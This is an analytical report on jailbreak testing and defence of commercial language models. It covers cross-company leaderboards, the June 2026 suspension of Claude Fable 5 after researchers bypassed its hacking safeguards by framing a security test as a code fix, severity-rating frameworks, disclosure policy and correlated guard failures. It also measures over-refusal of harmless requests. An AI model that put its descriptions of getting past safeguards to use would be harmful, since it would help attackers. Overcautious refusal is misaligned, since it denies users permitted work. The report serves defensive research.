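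Keeping the prompts and the judge the same isolates the effect of the jailbreaks, which FAR.AI's counts don't do. But the gap alone can mislead. A model whose safe rate falls from 98% to 80% has a gap of 18 points. A model whose safe rate falls from 60% to 55% has a gap of only 5 points, but it gives more than twice as many unsafe replies under attack (45% versus 20%). Goel and colleagues therefore also grade both safe rates.

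Their 2025 draft covers only open-weight models and doesn't name them, so the bank could not use it to choose a supplier. Its prompts come from a practice set that developers can use while building their models, so a model may have already trained on similar prompts.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the findings. A rival's tests, like attacks developed on another model, are useful because the developer hasn't spent months tuning against them. But because each company used its own tests, the results don't form a ranking like FAR.AI's. Each company also had a commercial interest in how the other looked, though publishing both sets of findings gave each a reason to be fair.

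The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan (2026) launched in December, is broader. Its 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with Nvidia, cover topics including prompt injection, chemical and biological risks, and agents that cheat on their tasks. Anyone may reuse the results. Gray Swan also does private testing for AI companies, so it may be ranking its own clients. It says it pays for the public tests itself, keeps control of the findings and has a published policy on conflicts of interest.

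Google did much better on prompt injection. iAfrica, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, gives attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks for two Gemini 4 models, the lowest in the test, and 94.3% for an open-weight Nvidia model, the highest. Google may have improved its safeguards since Gemini 3.1 Pro, or its models may resist prompt injection better than jailbreaks. Either way, a company's rank on one kind of attack isn't a reliable guide for customers to its rank on another. The tracker also found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, which FAR.AI's fixed prompts were unlikely to reveal.

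### Effort and capability

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies reports only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, although more capable models might be expected to recognise disguised requests better. Capability scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2=0.097$). Davies attributes the gains in robustness to engineering effort, citing the rise from ten minutes to seven hours in the time needed to break a leading system.

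The low figure is good evidence that capability alone doesn't make a model secure. It is weaker evidence that effort does, because the calculation doesn't measure effort. The two versions of Grok offer some support, because the newer model became harder to break in only one domain. So do the two most robust models on the leaderboard, whose developers had spent about a year improving their layers. If Davies is right, a developer can't rely on the next generation of its model to solve the problem.

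### From a failed test to a repair

A failed test identifies an attack, a model and a domain, but not which safeguard should have caught the attack, because outsiders see only the final reply. Only the developer can do most of the remaining work. It has to reproduce the failure, find out whether a guard missed the prompt or the model's training failed to prevent the reply, and change the part at fault. It then has to test the repair on new attacks that use the same mechanism and on harmless requests.

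FAR.AI made the job easier by giving each company the full findings before publication. Timm and colleagues add that their software could produce millions of attacks for developing safeguards. But a company that trains its models on combinations of the same 67 building blocks will do better on the next edition of the test even if its models are no safer against other attacks. To measure real improvement, FAR.AI would need to keep some building blocks secret until after the test.

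Google and SpaceXAI could each have found these weaknesses by running the same public techniques on their own models. The random search that broke Gemini 18 times cost about $5,000. But they needed a cross-company test to learn that two competitors already stopped every one of these attacks. That makes it harder to argue that the problem has no practical solution, and it gives customers a reason to ask for fixes.

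Customers can also act on the results without waiting for the developer. The bank could move sensitive work to a more robust model, or put its own guard in front of a weak model in the domains where that model failed. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the Minimal Standard, which would give a developer with a poor result a financial reason to fix its model.

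## Sharing jailbreak reports between developers: the Claude Fable 5 suspension

Developers also learn about jailbreaks from reports by competitors, customers and independent researchers. In June 2026 one such report led the US government to restrict two of Anthropic's models three days after their release. Much of the dispute that followed was about how serious a jailbreak is if other companies' models already give the same help.

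### From Amazon's report to the suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding *vulnerabilities* (flaws in software that an attacker can use) and writing *exploits* (code that uses them). Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against using it for these tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it for defensive security.

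Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Techzine reports that they simply presented a security test as a request to fix code.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the fullest account of the next day. Amazon called administration officials on Thursday evening, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing both under export controls,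 which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for variations on the technique, which would be a better test of the classifier. When the classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says this older model can find the same vulnerabilities, so a blocked user may still get much the same answer.

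### The dispute over severity

Anthropic's main defence was that Amazon's researchers had obtained nothing special. In Anthropic's own tests, many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. Techzine also considered the jailbreak minor at most, but admitted that it knew few of the specifics.

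The government's account comes mostly from unnamed sources. One accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. An administration official said that other companies' models were not national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos.

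The two sides were partly judging different things. Anthropic was judging the answers that the researchers got, while the officials were worried about the model that produced them. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the answers, but it can't settle the officials' worry, because a weaker and a stronger model can both succeed at an easy task. Settling it would require trying the technique on software whose flaws only a model like Mythos can find. Anthropic says that the technique didn't expose the ability to find such flaws, but its post doesn't describe a test of this kind.

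The claim that other models gave the same results could also mean two things. Other models might find these vulnerabilities when a user simply asks, because their developers consider the work harmless. Blocking it on Fable 5 would then protect almost nobody. Or other models might do it only when a user sends them the same jailbreak, which would mean that the prompt transfers and several companies have a flaw to fix. Anthropic doesn't say how it prompted the other models. It describes the work as routine defence, which suggests the first explanation, but a developer could use the same argument to play down a dangerous jailbreak that works on everyone's models.

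### Anthropic's draft severity scale

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. It had already sorted such help into four categories, from prohibited to benign, based partly on what other companies' models can do. Finding a vulnerability that other widely available models can't easily find is high-risk, and Fable 5's classifiers should block it. Finding one that those models can already find is low-risk, so the boundary between high and low risk moves whenever a competitor releases a better model. The classifiers also block many low-risk requests as a safety margin, and Anthropic says the jailbreaks reported so far have unlocked only requests within that margin.

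The draft has four parts:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- *Breadth* is the number of different targets and kinds of attack it works for.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

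The scorer adds up the four scores and converts the total into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the calculated level is a minimum, which the scorer can raise if, for example, no fix is likely soon.

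Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when nothing else could, would have scored high on capability gain. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

By Anthropic's account of Amazon's report, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension produced a capability gain of about zero, so it would probably be rated CJS-0. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though this doesn't make the scale wrong. Techzine objected to one company laying the groundwork for the whole industry's rules and noted that OpenAI was not among the named partners.

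### The Frontier Model Forum's four scores

OpenAI is a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, which published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. The framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft and also covers only hacking. It is open for comment until December 21, and Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

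Each score runs from 0 to 3. The first two in the table measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood.

| Score | What earns a 0 | What earns a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Attacks about as capable as those of a model with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
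| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model throughout | A novice can get an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores add up to a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and sets both a floor and a ceiling on the rating, so a jailbreak with no capability gain can't get a high rating just by being easy to find and use. The developer should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, but through its ordinary policies and security procedures.

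Suppose a tester finds a role-play prompt that works on model A. With it, the model finds flaws that existing tools miss, though fewer than it would without safeguards, so the prompt scores 2 for capability gain. It also gets the model to write malware, so it scores 3 for scope. The user has to correct the model a few times, so it scores 2 for deployment. A specialist needed several weeks and a lot of paid queries to find the prompt, so it scores 1 for discovery. The total is 8 out of 12.

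### Whether transfer changes the rating

Suppose that the same prompt also works on models B and C, from two other companies. Kumari's *Explained* summarises the four scores as questions about what the jailbreak unlocks, how broad that is, and how easily people can use and find it. None of the scores, including scope, which counts kinds of attack, reflects how many models are affected. The total therefore stays at 8, although three companies now have to make repairs and an attacker blocked by one company can switch to another's model.

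Transfer can still affect the rating indirectly. If model C is open-weight, attackers can search for the prompt on their own computers, which might raise the discovery score. More worryingly, transfer could lower the rating, because a jailbroken model's capability gain is measured against what is already available, and that may include the jailbroken versions of B and C.

Put an attacker's abilities on an invented scale from 0 to 10. Without the prompt, the best available tools reach 2. With it, each of the three models reaches 7. If the person rating model A treats B and C as existing tools, the gain is $7-7=0$, and the same calculation gives zero for B and for C. Three developers could each conclude that their own jailbreak adds nothing. The gain from the prompt itself is

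$$7-2=5,$$

because 2 is all the attacker would have if everyone blocked it. To avoid the problem, a scorer could measure capability gain against a world in which every affected developer has repaired its model. Neither framework's published description makes this rule explicit. The case is realistic, since many of FAR.AI's attacks were universal on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A different scale, from the AI bug-bounty company 0DIN, counts transfer directly. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses the formula

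$$10\times(0.25\,B_V+0.15\,B_M+0.3\,R+0.3\,F),$$

where $B_V$ is the share of tested companies affected, $B_M$ is the share of tested models affected, $R$ is the share of harmful subjects the technique can be adapted to, and $F$ is the quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works for two of three subjects and has an answer quality of 0.8. It scores 6.95. If it worked on only one of the ten models, the score would be 5.05.

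But 0DIN's formula doesn't consider whether the attacker could get the same help elsewhere, so a jailbreak that works on many models can score well for producing information available in any library. A useful report would include both the capability gain, which shows how much harm the prompt could do, and the list of affected models, which shows who needs to know about it.

### Turning a report into a defence

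Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much protection a developer can get from a few observed jailbreaks. Their method has a language model summarise the strategy behind an observed prompt, then write new prompts in the same style for other harmful requests. They generated 1,000 attempts for each strategy and combined them with harmless prompts from real users. The method produces many versions of one known attack, unlike large attack collections, which gather varied attacks from many attackers.

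Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the examples. They fine-tuned a guard on them, trained a simpler classifier on numerical representations of the prompts, showed the guard the five most similar examples each time it checked a prompt, generated text patterns to block, and generated a protective suffix to add to each user's prompt. The tests covered six jailbreak strategies and three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B), with Llama Guard 2 in front of each model.

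Fine-tuning the guard on one example of each strategy worked best. It cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on new prompts that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% on altered versions. For an attack that had worked half the time, these reductions would leave success rates of 0.2% and 3.2%. Blocking text patterns also cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but it was much weaker against the altered versions, probably because it depends on wording.

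The fine-tuned guard refused harmless prompts only slightly more often than before. Peng and colleagues suggest that the increase was small partly because they trained the guard on the same collection of ordinary conversations they used to measure refusals. They had also set its blocking threshold to keep refusals at their earlier level.

The "unfamiliar" attacks were variations on strategies that the guard had already seen, so the results don't show that it would stop an unrelated strategy. For ciphers, the observed examples used a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes, and the altered version used Morse code. The attacks were also static. The published averages combine three models, so they don't show whether an example seen on one company's model would protect another's. Such protection seems likely for a guard that reads only text, but whether it occurs is the main thing a developer would want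 to know before relying on shared reports.

A limited search found no later paper that repeats the test on 2026 models. The closest recent case is Fable 5's new classifier, which Anthropic had ready within 18 days of the export-control order. Anthropic hasn't described the training data, so it is unclear whether the company generated more examples from Amazon's in the same way.

The method also needs at least one working prompt. Other developers can use a severity rating to decide how urgently to act, but they can't train a guard on it. The prompt is therefore the most useful part of a report, but it would also do the most damage if it leaked.

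### Obstacles to sharing

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe the problem from the researcher's side in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Both have a stake in the problem, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave's FAR.AI tests models for developers.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must first sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. It isn't clear whether a researcher who signs may tell a second company that the same prompt works on its model, although prompts that work on several companies' models are the ones that most need sharing.

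Other companies offer less. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta don't accept jailbreaks in their programmes for reporting security flaws, if they have such programmes. Google directs people to feedback buttons inside its products because it says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results support the view that such fixes can be quick, although Google could reasonably reply that blocking known strategies doesn't fix the underlying weakness. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

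Researchers also take a legal risk, because prompting a model for harmful answers breaks the developer's terms of use, and the usual legal protection for security research may not cover jailbreaks. Developers have reasons to avoid reports too. A written record of a known danger could help someone sue the company for negligence, and a company that advertises strong safeguards has little reason to rate a jailbreak as severe.

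The Fable 5 case may have given developers another reason not to tell competitors or officials about flaws in their own models, since they now know that the government may shut a model down within a day. The government source's version would instead encourage reporting, because it implies that a quick repair would have prevented the order. Companies' willingness to report will depend partly on which version they believe.

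Each recipient of a working prompt also increases the risk that attackers will get it. If ten companies receive one and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it before the repairs are finished, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-0.98^{10}\approx 18\%.$$

These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer might reasonably hesitate to send every jailbreak to everyone.

### Proposed remedies

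A company can make some changes on its own. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality agreements to protect full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers report a jailbreak to governments and other affected developers immediately and publish a general description later. They also want year-round reporting channels, public grading rules and a right of appeal to an independent expert.

Anthropic's new channel for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 already does some of this. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. A bank that found a prompt that worked on both Fable 5 and another supplier's model could report it to Anthropic and warn the other supplier. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel doesn't cover chemical or biological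 weapons. Anthropic also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response, but it didn't promise to send individual jailbreaks to its competitors.

The Frontier Model Forum has an information-sharing agreement whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the companies to use it regularly and to publish how much they use it. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether reports are reaching the developers that need them.

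Their larger proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports, grade them by one set of rules, notify all affected developers at once and give them a limited time to make repairs before the researcher could publish. It could also securely store shared examples for training guards. The proposal is based on CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated repairs to software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, though developers don't have to take part.

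Simultaneous notice would help with ratings that cancel each other out, because one organisation would see that the same prompt works on several models and could rate it once. That organisation could also limit leaks by testing a developer's model itself, as Gray Swan does, and releasing the prompt only if the model fails.

Open-weight models fit this system poorly. A software company can send an update to its users, but the developer of an open-weight model can't change copies that people have already downloaded. If a jailbreak works on such a model, publishing it remains dangerous however long the clearinghouse waits. Techzine also doubts that Chinese developers, which publish many of the strongest open-weight models, would follow an American framework. A clearinghouse could still help companies that run their models on their own servers, if it could keep some prompts confidential even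 after those companies had fixed the problem.

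## What cross-model and single-model defences cost

A clearinghouse for jailbreak reports would add to developers' expenses. They already pay for attacks to train on, computing power and testing, and false refusals annoy their users. The table lists the known costs of seven defences. "Unmeasured" means a limited search found no published figure, though the company involved may have its own.

| Defence | Attack generation | Training | Added computation per query | False refusals | Testing | Coordination | Time to respond |
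|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (Inception v3) trained on other models' attacks | One gradient per altered picture | 280 passes through the data, up from 187 | None | 1.6–2.2 points more errors on unaltered pictures | Attacks from three unused models | None | Unmeasured |
| MixAT on Zephyr 7B | Under $1 for paraphrases | About $11 | None | 26% of XSTest's harmless requests | 40 harmful requests | None | Unmeasured |
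| Gemini 2.5's tuning | Under $10 per trigger | Unmeasured | None | Unmeasured | 2,160 queries to find one trigger | None | Unmeasured |
| WildJailbreak | About 262,000 prompts, price unmeasured | Up to 60,000 safety examples | None | 1.6% of harmless look-alikes | Unmeasured | None, data is public | Unmeasured |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | About 1% | 0.05% of traffic | About 1,736 hours of attacks | Within one company | Unmeasured |
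| AI Security Leaderboard | 1,500 attacks from 67 building blocks | None | None | Unmeasured | Random search: about $3,700 (Grok), $5,000 (Gemini) | Findings sent to each company | One week for the three newest models |
| Fable 5's new classifier | One outside report | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Higher in coding, size unmeasured | Unmeasured | Amazon, Anthropic and the US government | 18 days |

The false-refusal figures can't be compared directly, because MixAT's 26% comes from requests designed to provoke refusals, while the 0.05% comes from ordinary traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons or hacking. The least is known about response time. It matters a great deal for shared reports, since a warning does little good if the repair takes months.

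### A cost model with invented prices

Suppose a company has $N$ models. Let $A$ be the cost of generating a set of attacks, $T$ the cost of training one model on it, and $S$ the cost of testing one model against the attacks from one source. If the company tunes each model separately, it pays for everything $N$ times:

$$N(A+T+S).$$

If it pools, it pays for one set of attacks, spread over all $N$ models, and trains every model on that set. To learn which attacks carry over, it also tests every source's attacks on every target, which takes $N^2$ tests:

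$$A+NT+N^2S.$$

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives $(N-1)(A-NS)$. Pooling therefore takes fewer resources when $A > NS$, that is, when a set of attacks requires more resources than testing one model against all the sources.

A shared guard needs one set of attacks, one round of training and a test in front of each model. After that it costs $g$ for each of $Q$ queries:

$$A+T+NS+gQ.$$

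Take four models and the invented prices $A$ = $30,000, $T$ = $10,000 and $S$ = $2,000.

| Approach | Calculation (thousands of dollars) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tuning | 4 × (30 + 10 + 2) | $168,000 |
| Pooled training | 30 + 4 × 10 + 16 × 2 | $102,000 |
| Shared guard, before any queries | 30 + 10 + 4 × 2 | $48,000 |

At these prices, pooling is cheaper than separate tuning for up to 14 models. The two cost the same at 15, and above 15 the tests cost more than the company saves on attacks.

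The saving depends on generating fewer attacks. With four models, the pool contains a quarter as many attacks on each model as separate tuning would produce. If the company generated a full set for every model and then pooled them, it would pay $192,000, more than for separate tuning. So pooling saves money only if training on attacks against one model also helps defend the others.

Suppose a query costs one cent to answer and the guard adds 1%, or $0.0001. The guard would then be cheaper than pooled training for the first 540 million queries, and cheaper than separate tuning for the first 1.2 billion. A company that handles 20 million queries a day would reach those totals after 27 and 60 days. If the guard added 23.7%, as Anthropic's 2025 version did, it would stay cheaper than pooled training for little more than a day.

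New attacks keep appearing, so the company has to repeat all this work. If it does so weekly, the guard costs about $62,000 each time, including a week of queries, and pooled training costs $102,000. If it does so every 90 days, the guard costs $228,000 and pooled training is much cheaper. A guard therefore suits a company that expects frequent repairs. It also suits customers with little traffic. A bank that sends 100,000 queries a day would pay $10 a day to run the guard, or $80 if it couldn't use a probe and needed eight times as much computation.

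The cost model is based on the unlikely assumption that all three approaches protect equally well, and it leaves out false refusals. A defence that takes no extra computation can be the most expensive one if it refuses more harmless requests. If each of these refusals costs the company ten cents in lost business, one extra refusal per 1,000 requests costs as much as running the guard.

### Measuring false refusals with FORTRESS

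Scale AI's FORTRESS benchmark (2025) has 500 public pairs of harmful and harmless prompts covering weapons, terrorism and political violence, and crime. One pair matches a request for a laboratory procedure for making a nerve agent with a request for one for making aspirin. The testers wrote the harmful prompts while attacking a roughly even mix of models from different companies, because prompts refined on one company's model could bias the results against that company.

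For each harmful prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a dangerous answer would contain. Three language models from different companies answer these questions about each reply, and the majority decides. If reply $i$ gets $y_i$ yes answers out of $q_i$ questions, the model's average risk score is

$$\frac{100}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500}\frac{y_i}{q_i}.$$

A reply that meets three of five criteria contributes 60 to the average. The over-refusal score is the percentage of the 500 harmless prompts that the model refuses. Lower is better for both scores.

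| Model | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.6 |

The paper's abstract gives DeepSeek-R1's over-refusal score as 0.06, which must be an error because even one refusal in 500 would give a score of 0.2.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet would clearly win a test of harmful prompts alone. But o1 looks like the better compromise for many uses, because it gives somewhat more harmful help but refuses only about a quarter as many harmless requests. A developer can improve both scores at once, even though these four models seem to show a simple trade-off. On Scale AI's website, where the scores also cover private prompts, Claude Opus 4 has a risk score of 27.61 and an over-refusal score of 2.52. The older and smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku does worse on both, at 30.41 and 13.16.

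FORTRESS has two limits as a measure of how often a defence refuses harmless requests. Its harmless prompts share a subject with the harmful ones but generally drop the suspicious style, so, like XSTest's, they reveal little about whether a defence refuses harmless requests written in that style. The test is also too small to detect rare refusals. A guard that refuses 0.05% of requests would refuse an average of 0.25 prompts out of 500. Even 5,000 conversations may be too few. Anthropic measured a 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals for its 2025 guard on a sample of that size, and says the rise was not statistically significant.

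### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose that each of four models has its own defence, and that each defence fails against some attack with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one defence fails is

$$1-0.9^4\approx 0.34,$$

and the chance that all four fail is $0.1^4=0.0001$. If all four models rely on one defence of equal strength, they fail together, so both probabilities are 0.1.

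Somebody who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one model to answer, so the shared defence is better against this attacker. It gives them a 10% chance of success, compared with 34% against independent defences. But some harm requires every defence to fail. If the bank releases a large payment only when four models all approve it, a fraudster has one chance in 10,000 against independent defences and one in ten against a shared one. The same arithmetic applies to four guards stacked in front of a single model.

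The average number of failures is 0.4 whether or not the models share a defence, but sharing one makes the failures happen at the same time.

Real defences probably fall between these extremes. In a simple model of this, all four defences share one outcome with probability $c$ and otherwise fail independently. The chance that all four fail is then

$$0.1c+0.0001(1-c),$$

and $c$ is also the correlation between any two of the defences. With $c$ at only 0.1, the chance that all four fail rises a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to about 0.01, while the chance that at least one fails barely changes, from 0.34 to 0.32. Someone who wrongly assumes independence will therefore make a small error about the attacker who needs one model and a huge one about the safety of stacked defences.

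The assumption of equal strength is also doubtful. Four companies that share a defence could afford a better one, but attackers would have more reason to try to break it.

A defence's failure rate varies with the attack. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a guard on the small model Vicuna-7B let through 3% of attacks from one automated search and 19% from another that used a thirtieth of the budget. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe replies when attacked than when not. Struppek and colleagues broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost every time with other low-skill attacks.

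### Do different models fail on the same prompts?

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They trained base models on 25 collections of data, with three separate *pretraining* runs (the initial training on text) for each. They then gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models with about a billion weights each. Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each pair of models, the researchers correlated how often the two failed to refuse each prompt, correcting for the noise of having only 20 replies.

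| What the two models share | Correlation | Chance that a prompt which nearly always works on one also does on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Data and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Here "nearly always" means at least nine times in ten. As the paper's title suggests, two pretraining runs on identical data produce models with noticeably different weaknesses. But even at 0.779, those weaknesses are far from independent. That figure may overstate the similarity between different companies' models, because all 150 models had the same design and safety training. The models are also tiny by current standards, and a reply can be harmless without being a refusal.

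In the same study, the best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on a second copy from the same pretraining run in 67% of pairs, but in only 27% of pairs when the second model came from a different run. A company whose four products share a base model might therefore need fewer than the full 16 tests. It would still need some tests on each product, because in practice products differ by much more than the order of their safety examples. When the company pretrains a new base model, it should search for attacks again, even if the data hasn't changed.

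Part of any such correlation comes from differences in difficulty between requests. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes that two models which both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than independence predicts, even if neither has influenced the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to separate this effect from weaknesses that safeguards share. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, attacked each one separately with 100 harmful requests, and recorded which requests got through. The guard model blocked nearly everything in this test. Correlations between pairs of the other safeguards ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, but two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.620. Accounting for how hard it was to make the model comply with each request removed 71% of the association between safeguards.

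This doesn't restore the comforting 0.0001. Suppose half of all requests get past each defence with probability 0.19 and the other half with probability 0.01. The average is still 0.1, and the defences are independent for any given request. The chance that all four fail is nevertheless

$$\frac{0.19^4+0.01^4}{2}\approx 0.00065,$$

more than six times the earlier figure. The cause matters when choosing a remedy. If defences fail together because they work in the same way, replacing one with a different kind could help. If they fail together because some requests are hard for every defence to recognise, the developer has to improve protection for those requests.

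Alotaibi and Ahmed used different prompts against each safeguard, so these correlations show which requests an attacker can unlock, not whether one prompt would defeat several safeguards. Five of the seven safeguards had no measurable effect on the main attack when used alone, but each extra layer can refuse harmless requests. Combining the safeguards' individual false refusal rates predicted that the complete stack would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but in testing it refused 83%.

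Evidence from larger models concerns ordinary mistakes, not jailbreaks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often in these cases, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that companies' models may become more alike as they improve. But the measure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they fail together. A tempting wrong answer may also have little in common with a jailbreak.

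In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Nogueira and colleagues studied code, which is closer to the bank's payment checks. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), they found that a majority vote among programs from five models gained less than half the reliability it would have gained if the programs' errors had been independent.

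These studies make it a poor assumption that defences meant to back each other up will fail independently. They don't give a value of $c$ for jailbreaks on current commercial models. The bank could estimate $c$ for its own suppliers by running the same attacks on all their models and counting how often the models fail together.

### Who pays when attackers move to the weakest model

FORTRESS also shows how much an attacker gains by choosing among models. When Scale AI took the highest-scoring reply to each harmful prompt from any of the 26 models it tested, the average risk score was 89.0, compared with 78.05 for DeepSeek-R1 alone and 14.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even if Anthropic had made Claude perfectly safe, an attacker with access to the other 25 models would still have scored at least 78.05.

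An attacker only has to pay to break the cheapest model that will do the job. In FAR.AI's July test, that was Grok, at $58. Repairing Grok alone would have raised the attacker's cost only to $278, the cost of breaking Gemini, and spending more on the two models that resisted every attack would not have changed it. If two models had been tied at $58, the first company to repair its model would have paid for the whole repair without raising the attacker's cost.

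This makes companies likely to underinvest. Suppose the maker of the weakest model could repair it for $42,000 and expects to save $10,000 in lawsuits and bad publicity, while the public would avoid $200,000 in harm. The repair is worth making, but the company would lose $32,000 by making it. Without the repair, its customers get a cheaper or less restrictive model, and the victims of attacks bear most of the harm. Companies with strong safeguards pay for guards and testing, and users tired of refusals may leave them for the competitor that attackers also prefer.

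Their spending still has value, because the weakest model may not be able to do what the attacker wants. As with the capability-gain scores for jailbreaks, a defence's value depends on how far its model is ahead of what attackers can get elsewhere. Some attackers will also give up or fail to find the weak model. Timm and colleagues say their dollar figures assume an attacker who has their tools, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay. They tested models, not attackers, so their results don't show how many attackers would switch models.

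Pooling attacks creates a similar problem. At the invented prices above, four companies sharing a $30,000 set of attacks would pay $7,500 each. But if attacks transfer as they did in the Gray Swan competitions, the company with the best safeguards would contribute the most valuable attacks and learn the least from the others'. That company would have little commercial reason to join unless the others paid it, customers demanded it, or a government required it.

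A shared guard would spread the cost more evenly, but companies deciding separately may underestimate its risks. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a shared decision rule can look best to each organisation that adopts it and still leave everyone worse off, because they then all make the same mistakes. A company choosing a guard will consider the price and its own false refusals, but it has much less reason to consider the added danger to other companies' users if everyone buys the same guard and somebody finds a way past it.
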